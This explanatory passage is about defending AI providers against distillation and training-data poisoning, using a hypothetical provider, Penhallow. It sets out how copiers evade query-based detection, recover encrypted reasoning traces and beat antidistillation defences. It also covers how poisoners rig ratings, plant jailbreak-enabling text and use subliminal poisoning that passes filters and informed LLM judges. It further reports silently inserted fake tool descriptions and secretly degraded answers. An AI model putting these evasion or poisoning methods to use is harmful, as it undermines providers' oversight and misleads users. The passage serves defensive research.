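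A provider can do better by combining signals before it bans anyone. Suppose Penhallow checks all 13,290 flagged accounts for links between them through payments or timing, and this second test flags 90 per cent of the hostile accounts and 1 per cent of the honest ones. About 2,990 hostile accounts and 100 honest ones remain, so 97 per cent of the remaining flags are correct. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. A company whose employees share a payment card and all run the same coding agent could fail both.

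The second test also misses some attackers. About 510 of the 3,500 hostile accounts get past one test or the other, and at 860 requests each, they could still collect almost 440,000 replies a day.

The detector does worse in the insurer's case. If only 35 accounts in a million were measuring the model's tendencies in order to plan an attack on its training, a detector with the original error rates would flag about 300 honest accounts for each hostile one it caught. A 95 per cent detection rate is also far too optimistic for traffic designed to resemble ordinary questions.

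### Queries that no observer can tell apart

Defenders have a theoretical reason not to rely on the content of queries alone. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) studies how someone can learn from queries without revealing to an observer what they are learning. One motivation was drug design, where a company might want an outside laboratory to run experiments without finding out what the results mean.

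In 2023, Karchmer used this idea to prove a limit on defences that analyse the distribution of a customer's queries. Such a defence has to let honest customers use the model freely and catch attackers before they can reconstruct it. Karchmer proved that no efficient defence of this kind can do both for all models that a decision tree of polynomial size can represent, provided that a certain cryptographic problem is as hard as experts believe. Polynomial size means that the tree's size grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features.

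The cryptographic problem is called learning parity with noise. Someone hides a string of bits, such as 1011, and gives out random strings, such as 1101, each with an answer showing whether it and the hidden string have an odd or even number of 1s in the same positions. These two share two, so the answer is "even". If every answer were correct, anyone could find the hidden string by solving simple equations. But a fraction of the answers are wrong at random, and nobody knows a fast way to find the string despite the errors. Karchmer's theorem needs a strong form of the assumption that this problem is hard, under which even some very slow methods fail.

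An attacker who knows the hidden string can use this kind of noise to disguise queries and still make sense of the answers. An observer who doesn't know the string can't efficiently distinguish the disguised queries from innocent ones. The attacker can also choose all the queries in advance, so waiting for suspicious follow-up questions wouldn't help. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) likewise concludes from this line of work that a provider can't efficiently stop these attacks by analysing only the distribution of queries.

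The theorem concerns decision trees, and the disguise requires honest traffic to be simple, such as inputs whose features vary independently. Questions written by real people don't have that simple structure, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone can secretly copy a chat assistant. It also doesn't cover evidence outside the queries, such as a shared payment card. Providers therefore have good reason to spend money on linking accounts as well as on better prompt classifiers, especially since such evidence helped expose most of the campaigns they have traced.

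### Finding traces in a finished copy

A provider that misses the queries may still be able to detect the copying in the student model, for example if it has watermarked the assistant's answers. Before each token, the provider uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two halves, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the "green" half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that a student trained on watermarked answers picks up a measurable trace of this preference.

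Suppose Penhallow suspects that a rival's model was trained on watermarked text, and has it write 10,000 tokens. If the model never learned from such text, about 5,000 tokens should be green, with a standard deviation of √10,000/2, or 50. A count of 5,200 is four standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance about three times in 100,000. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, the same 52 per cent would be only 1.3 standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance about one time in ten. Penhallow can therefore detect a very faint trace if it can collect enough text. It has to leave out repeated phrases, because counting them would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

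A positive result shows that the student learned from watermarked text, but not how the rival got that text. The rival may have queried the assistant, bought conversations from a reseller or collected web pages on which customers had posted Penhallow's answers. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because a rival who suspects a watermark can have another model paraphrase the answers before training. Paraphrasing replaces many of the word choices that carry the watermark.

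Dziedzic and colleagues point out a more basic limit, which is that an owner needs at least some access to a copy to prove that someone copied the model. A rival who sells an assistant has to let people query it, including Penhallow, but the insurer can keep its surrogate private, and Penhallow would then never get to test it.

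## Changing the answers so that they teach a copier less

A watermark helps Penhallow only after someone has trained a copy. Output perturbation could help earlier by making the answers worse training material. But the rival and the customers read the same answers, so a change that teaches the rival less may also make the answer less useful to customers. Most users lose nothing when a probability is hidden, but altering the text can make a correct answer wrong.

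### Rounding and hiding scores

Few people who use a chat assistant ever look at its probabilities, so rounding or withholding them is the least noticeable change. Rounding alone does not stop an attacker from copying a small model. If Penhallow rounds its claims classifier's scores to one decimal place, the three queries that recovered weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5 return 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. The same calculation gives weights of 1.79 and −0.81 and a bias of 0.41. This copy is rough but usable, and the attacker can improve it with more queries. Withholding the scores works better. In the 2016 attacks on small models, it multiplied the number of queries needed by 20 to 100.

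Hiding scores protects a chat assistant much less, because a rival that trains on text doesn't need them. Some providers have also restricted what developers can send. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes prefill, a feature that lets a developer write the beginning of the model's answer. DeepSeek offers it, while Anthropic removed it from Claude starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

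### Summaries and encrypted reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now show a summary of the reasoning trace and leave the final answer unchanged. A customer of Penhallow might read "I adjusted the base price for age" followed by "84 euros", without seeing the multiplication. The drawback for honest readers is that summaries can introduce false statements and leave out key steps. Summaries also reportedly stop models from leaking passwords and API keys they have memorised, which is a benefit unrelated to copying.

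OpenAI and Anthropic also return the full trace in an encrypted form that the customer can't read, and a developer's program can attach it to a later request. In 2026, Panfilov and colleagues showed that another model from the same provider could reveal the trace's contents. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues used a variant of this attack on two commercial models in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In more than 99 per cent of cases, the recovered trace matched the length that the provider reported. Google had already fixed this vulnerability in Gemini, and the researchers reported their findings to the providers. Encryption therefore protects a trace only if none of the models that can read it will reveal it.

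A copier may not need the full trace. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a serious copier would follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which improves the student further. In their experiments, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 19.8 per cent on three mathematics tests after imitation alone, 24.3 per cent after reinforcement learning alone and 30.5 per cent after imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

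They then tested summaries of the teacher's reasoning as a defence. A small open model wrote plausible reasoning from each summary and final answer, and the student trained on these reconstructions before reinforcement learning. With an open teacher, whose real traces were available for comparison, the student scored about the same on the two harder tests as one trained on the real traces. Training on the real traces had raised the final score on one of those tests, Minerva, from 17.3 to 23.6 per cent.

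The results were similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. For Gemini Flash 3.6, Javaheri and colleagues had no full traces to compare. They also trained a student on the small model's own reasoning, without any summaries. This gave no benefit, so the useful information must have come from the summaries. The experiments covered only mathematics and students of 3 billion parameters, and a small gap in favour of the real traces appeared after a second round of training. Still, the results weaken Lambert's view that answers without the original reasoning would be very hard to train on.

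Anthropic may also use a less visible measure. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which indicated that the service silently added descriptions of non-existent tools to the model's instructions in some sessions. Anyone recording those sessions as training data would have collected the false descriptions too.

### From distorted scores to distorted text

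Researchers first tried to mislead copiers by distorting the scores of image classifiers. In prediction poisoning, Orekondy and colleagues altered the returned probabilities so that the copier's gradients would point away from the useful direction. In gradient redirection (2022), Mazeika and colleagues steered those gradients in a direction the defender chose. Such defences generally made the scores less useful to honest customers, and if a defence always applied the same distortion, attackers could learn to undo it.

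Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to text in *Antidistillation Sampling*. A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the provider can tilt the choice towards tokens that would harm a model trained on them, in effect poisoning the copier's training data.

Penhallow doesn't know what student the rival will train, so it uses a proxy, a small model of its own that stands in for the student. Let θ be the proxy's weights and ℓ(θ) its error on tasks that Penhallow wants to protect, such as pricing problems. If the proxy trains for one small step of size η on token v, its weights become

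θ⁺ = θ + η∇log P(v),

where P(v) is the probability the proxy gives to v, and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. The harm done by that step is

Δ(v) = ℓ(θ⁺) − ℓ(θ).

A positive Δ(v) means that learning from the token makes the proxy worse. Penhallow then chooses the next token with probability proportional to

exp(log T(v)/τ + λΔ(v)).

T(v) is the probability of token v under the teacher, here Penhallow's assistant. The temperature τ controls how random the choice is, and λ controls how strong the defence is. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary sampling. Savani and colleagues call the added term a penalty, though it makes tokens that harm the copier's training more likely.

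Computed this way, the method is far too slow. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, Penhallow would have to try 100,000 training steps, and measure the proxy's error after each, before writing a single token. A short argument removes nearly all of this work. For a very small step,

Δ(v)/η ≈ ∇ℓ · ∇log P(v).

The division by η only rescales Δ, so λ can absorb it. The right-hand side is the value that *The Distillation Game* defines for a reply, with the sign reversed and applied to a single token. Penhallow can compute g = ∇ℓ once and store it, but it would still need a separate gradient of log P(v) for every token.

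The dot product has a second meaning, however. It is also the rate at which log P(v) changes as the weights move in the direction g. Penhallow can estimate that rate by moving the weights a small distance ε and taking the difference:

Δ(v) ≈ [log P(v; θ + εg) − log P(v; θ)]/ε.

This is a finite-difference estimate. Moving along g increases the error, so θ + εg is a slightly worsened proxy, and the harmful tokens are those to which it gives a higher probability than the original does. Running each version once gives the estimate for the whole vocabulary, so the defence adds two runs of a small model per token. If ε is too large, the estimate is inaccurate, and if it is too small, the difference is lost to rounding. Savani and colleagues used 0.0001.

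Suppose the assistant is pricing a trip for a traveller over 65, and the next token could be "multiply", "apply" or "add". "Multiply" is correct because the next step is to multiply by the age factor, "apply" could lead to the same step, and "add" is wrong. In this example, ε = 0.01, λ = 0.05 and τ = 1.

| Token | Teacher | Proxy | Worsened proxy | Δ | Teacher with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
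| multiply | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −10.5 | 0.45 |
| apply | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.22 |
| add | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 22.3 | 0.33 |

For "add", the logarithm of 0.25/0.20 is 0.223, and dividing by 0.01 gives 22.3. Multiplying by λ gives 1.12, which multiplies the token's weight by e^1.12, or 3.05, raising it from 0.10 to 0.305. The weight of "multiply" falls to 0.413, and "apply" stays at 0.20. Dividing each weight by the total, 0.918, gives the last column. The wrong step is now more than three times as likely, and doubling λ would raise its probability to 0.68. The assistant might correct itself later in the trace, but a stronger defence makes that harder.

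### What the teacher loses

Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion parameters, a Qwen proxy with 3 billion and a Llama student of similar size, so the proxy and the student came from different families. They compared antidistillation sampling with raising the temperature, which also spoils the traces by making them more random. Raising the temperature pushed the student below its accuracy before distillation only when it cut the teacher's accuracy to 20 per cent, while antidistillation sampling achieved this with the teacher's accuracy at 70 per cent.

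That is a large improvement over random noise, but 70 per cent is still a poor score for this teacher. Without the defence, it scored 88.9 per cent in another group's test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The published samples show what customers would read. In one, from a setting where the teacher scored 70.8 per cent, the reasoning about a painter's sales includes the words "Aldo drinks fiber" and a refusal to help with sales calculations, followed by the correct answer. In a sample from a setting where it scored 28.4 per cent, much of the text is nonsense in several languages.

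Penhallow would also risk damaging its own next model. It retrains on web text, so if customers posted the altered traces online, that model could learn from material designed to damage a student.

### Hiding the changes

Text like this is easy for a copier to find and discard. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, tried to make the damage less obvious by deleting sentences from a finished trace. Their method, TARS, looks for sentences that receive unusually high attention from later parts of the reasoning. It first removes those that express doubt, make a plan or check earlier work, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". It never removes the problem statement or the final answer, so the teacher's measured accuracy can't change.

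Students learned less as TARS deleted more sentences. Hartman and colleagues also asked a language model to rate the coherence, fluency and completeness of the traces, and compared their method with antidistillation sampling.

| Defence | Teacher accuracy, MATH | Trace rating, MATH | Teacher accuracy, GSM8K | Trace rating, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 4.62 | 88.9% | 4.89 |
| Antidistillation sampling, λ = 0.08 | 53.8% | 4.44 | 38.6% | 3.04 |
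| Antidistillation sampling, λ = 0.18 | 40.2% | 2.97 | 11.4% | 1.35 |
| TARS, up to 5 sentences deleted | 54.7% | 4.34 | 88.9% | 4.68 |
| TARS, up to 30 sentences deleted | 54.7% | 2.56 | 88.9% | 1.06 |

Deleting five sentences was hard to notice by this measure, but deleting 30 from a short GSM8K solution left almost nothing coherent. Although accuracy is unchanged, a customer who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust an answer loses the parts in which the model checked its work. At least one test can also reveal TARS. On MATH, the next token in the shortened traces was harder for another language model to predict, by a factor of 1.2 with five deletions and 2.8 with 30, while antidistillation sampling hardly changed that measure.

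Two groups tested antidistillation sampling on GSM8K with the same teacher and proxy, but their results conflict. Libon and colleagues report a teacher accuracy of at least 70 per cent for every λ up to 0.107, whereas Hartman and colleagues report 38.6 per cent at λ = 0.08. The groups may have scored answers differently. Penhallow can't predict from either result how much accuracy its own assistant would lose, so it would have to measure the loss itself.

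Hartman and colleagues describe another 2026 variant, Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling, which is aimed at copiers with many accounts. It uses the same random choices to answer similar questions from different accounts, so additional accounts bring the copier less variety. Each user sees no disruption.

### Classifiers that keep their top answer

*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) found that the same defence worked worse on classifiers, even though they return their probabilities directly. The paper judged the defence by how many percentage points of accuracy the student loses for each point the teacher loses. A defence with a ratio of 1 is no better than offering customers a worse model. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the student lost 5.9 points and the teacher 12.2, a ratio of 0.48.

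The cause is that classifiers are extremely confident about most inputs and unsure about a few. A weak distortion has no visible effect on the confident cases, while a stronger one changes the label in the uncertain ones. ADS-C therefore sets a separate limit for each input. If t is the top label and j is a rival with a larger Δ, the top label stays the same as long as

λ < [log T(t) − log T(j)]/[Δ(j) − Δ(t)].

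Suppose the claims classifier gives "pay" 0.622 and "refer" 0.378, and the difference in Δ is 2. The logarithms of these scores differ by 0.50, so λ must stay below 0.25. For a claim with a "pay" score of 0.924 and the same difference in Δ, the logarithms differ by 2.50 and λ can go up to 1.25.

With these limits, the label that customers see never changed. Students still became less accurate, by 13.3 points on Tiny-ImageNet, 17.4 on CIFAR-100 and 29.6 on CIFAR-10. But the defense did not hurt an attacker who ignored the probabilities and trained on the labels alone. On the two CIFAR sets, that attacker's student beat one trained on the distorted probabilities by 17.1 and 29.7 points. Against an adaptive attacker, ADS-C therefore offers about as much protection as withholding the scores. Ullah and Khojasteh say the defense takes nothing away from customers, but they consider only the top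 label. An employee of Penhallow who uses the scores to decide which claims need a second look would be relying on distorted scores, and might prefer to have none.

### Copiers who clean the data and ask again

Libon and colleagues retested antidistillation sampling on 5,231 GSM8K questions, with the same models and training as the original study. They describe an attacker by the number of queries, the number of distinct questions, and the interface, meaning what the service accepts and returns. The original study assumed that an attacker would ask each question once and would not clean the replies.

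Deleting repeated passages from the replies, which takes no extra queries, raised the student's accuracy well above the reported figures. Distillation now improved the student at every defence strength that left the teacher's accuracy at 70 per cent or better. The attacker then repeated any question that got a wrong answer. With an average of two queries per question, the student almost fully recovered at the three weakest of the five defence settings. This took about 10,500 queries, which cost roughly $10 at Penhallow's price. Where the interface allowed prefill, supplying the first word of the reply added about 5 points, and with enough queries the student came close to full recovery at all five settings.

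The repeated queries work only if the attacker knows which answers are wrong. GSM8K comes with an answer key, but a rival collecting advice about travel insurance may not have one. Even so, the recovery from deleting repetition alone shows that the original test overstated the protection.

Libon and colleagues suggest allowing the attacker at least as many queries as an honest user would need to get correct answers from the altered model. If each attempt at a question has an independent 70 per cent chance of success, the user needs an average of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, queries per question. In a fair test, the attacker should therefore get more queries when a defence makes more answers wrong.

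Javaheri and colleagues changed a different assumption by training the student further with reinforcement learning after it had imitated the altered answers. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests. "Weak", "medium" and "strong" are settings that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 per cent of its normal level.

| Teacher's answers | Qwen student after imitation | Qwen after reinforcement learning | Llama student after imitation | Llama after reinforcement learning |
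|---|---|---|---|---|
| None used | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Weak defence | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Medium defence | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Strong defence | 13.1% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

For the half-billion-parameter Qwen student, the weak and medium defences looked effective after imitation, but the difference in average score vanished after reinforcement learning. The average is a poor test of the defence, because even unaltered answers raised the final score by only 0.3 points. The Minerva results are more informative, since unaltered answers raised the student's final score from 36.9 to 39.4 per cent. Students trained on weakly and moderately altered answers still reached 39.3 and 39.2 per cent.

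The 3-billion-parameter Llama student gave the opposite result. Training on unaltered answers added 3.6 points to its final average, but after training on altered answers it finished 2 to 3 points below a student that had never seen the teacher's answers. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that it may simply have had a worse teacher. If so, the rival would still end up with a weaker student, but Penhallow's customers, who use the same teacher, would also get worse answers. Weaker settings harmed the teacher less, but they did not noticeably harm the student, even before reinforcement learning.

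The paper's title therefore fits its results on summaries better than its results on antidistillation sampling, which failed with one student model but held with the other. The paper's broader argument doesn't depend on either result. A researcher who asks for a proof needs all the steps, and those steps would teach a student model just as well. Because a provider can't tell a researcher from a copier by looking at a single request, Javaheri and colleagues favour defences that examine many related requests together.

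### A checklist for judging a claimed defence

Someone evaluating a defence for Penhallow could ask these questions of the published test, or of the vendor selling the product:

1. How well does the student do without any of this teacher's answers, after the same further training? If the unaltered answers add little to that score, the test has little to say about the defence.
2. Did the testers measure the student after reinforcement learning as well as straight after imitation?
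3. Could the attacker delete damaged text, discard bad replies and rebuild missing steps?
4. Could the attacker ask each question more than once, at least as often as an honest user would need to?
5. Does the tested interface match Penhallow's, including scores, summaries and prefill? Any change to the interface calls for a new test.
6. Did the testers use students from several model families, different from the proxy?
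7. How much accuracy does the teacher lose, and does a simpler measure with the same cost do as well? Useful comparisons include a higher temperature, random changes of equal size and withholding the scores.
8. What do honest users lose that accuracy doesn't measure, such as readable reasoning or trustworthy probabilities?

None of the defences described here passes every item. TARS still worked when the attacker asked each question four times and kept the longest reply, but Hartman and colleagues did not report results after reinforcement learning. The attack on summaries is also a reason to test whether a small model could restore the sentences that TARS deletes.

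### Altering answers for suspects only

A provider could avoid harming most customers by altering answers only for accounts it suspects of copying. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American AI companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the alterations could include shallower reasoning, different but correct lines of reasoning and changes of style. The provider would not tell the account holder, but it would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators, who could otherwise unknowingly publish results about a degraded version of the model.

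A provider has reason to alter answers secretly, because copiers can work around a defence they notice. Anthropic reports that when it bans an account in a proxy network, a new one replaces it. A copier that doesn't notice the alteration keeps paying for poor answers and may spend far more on training with them. A provider can also accept more damage to the answers when only a few accounts receive them.

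A large copier may eventually discover a secret alteration. The agencies report that Chinese companies run quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures. Suppose Penhallow's alteration lowers accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent. A copier that sends about 290 questions with known answers through a suspected account, and as many through an unaffected one, has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Someone sending millions of requests can easily run this test, but an honest customer who asks ten questions a week has no realistic way to detect the change.

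The changes that affect answers least also seem the least likely to work. A student model can still learn well from a different but correct line of reasoning, and the copier can have another model rewrite the style. Shallower reasoning should hinder the student model more, but it also makes the answer worse for honest users who receive it.

Some honest customers will get worse answers too. In the earlier example, 9,965 of the 13,290 accounts the detector flagged were honest. If Penhallow banned these customers, they would notice at once and could appeal. If it quietly gave them worse answers, the assistant might not reason far enough to mention that a policy excludes an existing illness, and a customer could buy the policy without knowing there was anything to appeal. This kind of mistake is more likely when accounts are shared through resellers.

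CyberInsider reports that the recommendation covers only "high-confidence" cases. That would help a good deal, because in the example, after a second check for links between accounts, only about 100 of roughly 3,090 flagged accounts were honest. But SecureWorld points out that now that the advice is public, any heavy user may reasonably wonder whether a provider is silently downgrading their answers. Penhallow could record every altered answer so that it can at least correct them when it finds that a suspicion was wrong.

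### What a poisoner can still measure

The insurer wants to know which policy the assistant recommends and how often. It doesn't need the reasoning, so summarizing the reasoning hides nothing it wants. TARS preserves the final answer and ADS-C preserves the top label because honest users need them, but these are also what the insurer counts. Withholding log-probabilities raises the number of queries the insurer needs per topic from one to about 1,070, at a cost of roughly a dollar. The insurer would probably never receive covertly altered answers, since a thousand ordinary questions about travel give Penhallow little reason for suspicion.

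Penhallow could add noise to the recommendations themselves, but customers would suffer more than the insurer. Suppose the assistant chooses between policies A and B, and Penhallow swaps its choice at random in one answer out of ten. If the assistant's true rate of recommending A is p, the insurer observes

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

An insurer that knows about the swapping can subtract 0.1 and divide by 0.8 to recover p. The division enlarges the sampling error, so the insurer would need 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many queries for the same precision, about 1,670 instead of 1,070. The swapping would also give one customer in ten the wrong recommendation.

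Output perturbation can hinder a poisoner who needs a detailed copy of the model, because a copy trained on altered answers imitates the model less well. But the poisoner may be able to download a suitable public model instead, and in the experiments on recommenders, poison designed on an imperfect copy worked about as well as poison designed on the original. Someone who attacks through ratings needs only answers to rate, and can rate altered answers too.

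Withholding one kind of answer entirely is more effective. Javaheri and colleagues note that Anthropic's safeguards stop Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity queries, which reportedly defeated one attempt to distil its skills in that field. Penhallow could similarly have the assistant list every travel policy that meets a customer's needs, in random order, without recommending one. The insurer would then have no preference to measure, but customers would have to choose a policy themselves.

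## Protecting the training data from people who have studied the model

Penhallow has to assume that the insurer can measure the assistant's tendencies, because no usable service can refuse someone a few thousand ordinary questions. But web pages and ratings change the assistant's weights only if Penhallow trains on them, so Penhallow can limit what any one person contributes, check the material before training, and test the new model before releasing it.

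None of this does anything against distillation, because there the rival runs the training.

### Limiting what one account contributes

Suppose honest users give 990,000 ratings between two releases, and the insurer controls 1,000 accounts that give 500 each. The hostile accounts supply 500,000 of the 1,490,000 ratings, or 34 per cent. If Penhallow trains on at most 10 ratings from each account, the hostile accounts supply 10,000 of 1,000,000, or 1 per cent. This assumes that no honest user gives more than 10 ratings. If some do, the limit excludes some of their ratings too, and the hostile share is a little higher.

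*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* suggests basing such caps on honest users' activity, for example the median. Penhallow can let people click as often as they like and apply its cap only when it selects ratings for training. Honest users then don't notice the cap, and the insurer doesn't learn where it is set.

A small share of all ratings can still be a large share on one subject. If honest users give only 2,000 ratings on travel insurance and the insurer uses all 10,000 of its ratings there, it supplies 83 per cent of the ratings on that subject. A second cap, of one rating per account on each subject, would limit the insurer to 1,000 ratings, or a third of the total if the honest ones all come from different people. The number of malicious ratings matters as well as their share. Hillel and colleagues changed a small model's answers with 200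 malicious ratings, and honest ratings on other subjects did little to reduce the effect. Under a cap of 10 ratings per account, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit those 200 ratings instead of one.

Caps limit an attacker only if the checks on new accounts keep them from opening many. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes a program that sent 100 queries to Chatbot Arena and got past both of the site's bot checks.

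Penhallow can also choose at random which answers people may rate. If it asks for a rating on one answer in 50, the insurer needs about 10,000 queries to give 200 ratings, and more if only some of the answers are worth rewarding. Those queries cost only $10, but they would take one account 20 days at 500 a day and give Penhallow more traffic to examine. But Penhallow would also collect far fewer honest ratings.

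### Comparing accounts with trusted raters

Penhallow could pay staff to rate some of the same answers that the public rates, then check how often each account agrees with the staff. Suppose honest users agree 75 per cent of the time and hostile accounts 50 per cent. If Penhallow flags every account that agrees on 4 or fewer of 10 answers, it catches 38 per cent of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest ones. If it flags every account that agrees on 62 or fewer of 100 answers, it catches over 99 per cent and wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent. Penhallow can use 100 ratings to judge an account and still train on only 10 of them.

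An attacker can pass this test by rating honestly on everything except travel insurance. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* measured how well similar tactics work. When one kind of attacker cast about 20 per cent of its votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20 per cent, and the attacker lost less than 15 per cent of its gain in rank. Discarding unlikely votes helped only partly. When the site ignored every win by a model whose chance of winning, based on past results, was below 30 per cent, the best attacks still raised their target by 6 or 7 places. Penhallow should therefore compare each account's ratings with staff ratings separately for each subject, and collect extra staff ratings on subjects where someone could profit from a change.

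Removing raters can change the results even if none of them is hostile. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the raters with the most inconsistent answers from two preference datasets reversed the majority's judgement of what was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They regard much of the inconsistency as noise, so the change may be an improvement, but it is too large for Penhallow to make without checking its effect on the model.

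### Taking away the reward for exaggeration

A provider can combine ratings in a way that reduces what raters gain by lying, instead of trying to identify dishonest raters. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a rater can gain by lying, using an example with two raters and two possible answers. The first rater cares only about price details and the second only about what a policy covers (the insurance setting is added here). Answer A scores 0.5 on both price and coverage, while answer B scores 0.75 on price and 0 on coverage. The raters' total satisfaction is 1 with A and 0.75 with B, so the provider should choose A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike coverage details as much as the second likes them, their ratings of coverage cancel out and only price affects the choice. The provider then chooses B, and the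 first rater's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters can deliver as little as 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best choice would give, or a tenth with 10 raters. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem, which says that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Both kinds of rule can give bad results, because the fixed voter may want what everyone else dislikes and the two options may both be poor.

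They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, such as brevity, and takes the median across raters. If four raters value brevity at 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and a fifth claims to value it at 10, the average is 2.24 but the median is 0.3. To allow for uncertainty, the method chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimates that fit the data.

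With n ratings from each rater and d features, the satisfaction lost is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

ignoring constants and smaller factors. The first term arises because a median can differ from the average, and it shrinks as raters join. The second comes from errors in estimating each rater's values. If all the raters want the same thing the first term disappears, but the second keeps its factor of k. To bring it down to the level for a single rater, 100 raters would each have to give 10,000 times as many ratings. These are theoretical limits, so the real loss could be much smaller. They also assume that each reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the provider can adjust every feature independently.

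The median suits a small paid group better than the public because it needs many ratings from each person, and a cap of 10 ratings per person leaves too few. It also doesn't stop an attacker whose accounts outnumber the honest ones on a subject, since the attacker can then move the median wherever they want.

The method by Yang and colleagues for removing the most influential comparisons works with few ratings per person, but Penhallow would have to supply K, the maximum number of labels an attacker could have reversed. Capping the number of ratings used from each account helps to set K. If Penhallow expects at most 1,000 hostile accounts and uses 10 ratings from each, K is 10,000 and it discards 1 per cent of the data. With 500 ratings from each, it would have to discard a third of the data. Discarding honest comparisons also biases the model, and Yang and colleagues' upper bound on that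 bias grows in proportion to K. Their proofs cover only models that score answers with a weighted sum of features.

### Where a page came from and how old it is

Web text has no accounts to cap, so Penhallow needs other information about who wrote it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends combining filters with auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. For each page, Penhallow might record the address, the collection date and the date its crawler first saw the site. If 40 new sites praising one travel policy appeared in the same month, Penhallow would be able to see that in the records, even if each page looked ordinary.

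Such records also help after an attack. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that DeepSeek R1, after training on it, became easier to prompt into breaking its safety rules. A developer with good records could check whether the text had been in the training set, find other text from the same source, and leave all of it out of the next training run.

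Delaying the use of new web pages gives other people time to find problems in them first. Suppose Penhallow trains only on pages that are at least six months old. If the insurer publishes its pages just after a release, they will be too new for the next training run, four months later, and will first be used in the one after that. In the meantime, a site's owner may remove planted comments, or a search engine may identify the pages as spam. The insurer also has to wait eight months to see any effect, and by then its measurements will be of a model two versions old. However, a patient attacker can accept that, and the delay means the assistant won't know about recent policies unless it can search the web.

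### What filters miss

Filters can work very well on attacks whose text looks unusual. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that counts unusually frequent words and another that uses a language model as a judge. Each found every poisoned example in an older dataset that used a strange trigger word, but both failed almost completely on a new attack.

To build it, Draganov and colleagues had a model write short answers to ordinary questions while favouring a subject such as the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to that subject. The remaining answers looked harmless. One was just a statement that Charlotte Brontë wrote *Jane Eyre*. Models trained on these answers still came to prefer the subject, even when the trained model and the model that wrote the answers came from different developers. This is worse for defenders than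 the result of the experiments with owls and numbers, in which preferences mostly failed to pass between models with different starting points.

Draganov and colleagues tested filters based on word counts or a judge, and none flagged more than 6 per cent of the poisoned answers, about the same as the rate of false alarms on clean data. This was true even of a judge they had told exactly how the attack worked and which subject it favoured. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the subject when they asked for its favourite.

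| Subject | A tenth of answers removed at random | After the informed judge | After another model reworded every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Rewording helped most but left a strong preference in three of the four cases. The attack survived 11 defences in all, although one of them, a classifier trained on examples of the poison, removed the preference for Stalin in a smaller model.

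The insurer would find this attack hard to use. Its strength depended on the poisoned share of the data, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents. Poisoning 2,000 answers out of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000, and in the main experiments every answer was poisoned. A few hundred web pages among billions would probably not have this effect. The danger is greater when Penhallow takes a whole set of training answers from one outside supplier, in which case checking the supplier is more useful than checking the text.

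### A filter that outsiders can query

Suppose a filter lets through 5 per cent of the insurer's draft pages, and the insurer wants 250 pages in the training set. Without access to the filter, the insurer has to publish about 5,000 pages, and the 4,750 that fail give Penhallow plenty of evidence of a campaign. If the insurer can query the filter, it can test the 5,000 drafts privately for about $5 and publish only those that pass. The filter's answers also show which kinds of wording fail, so later drafts should pass more often. The spammer in Lowd and Meek's experiments used a test account in the same way.

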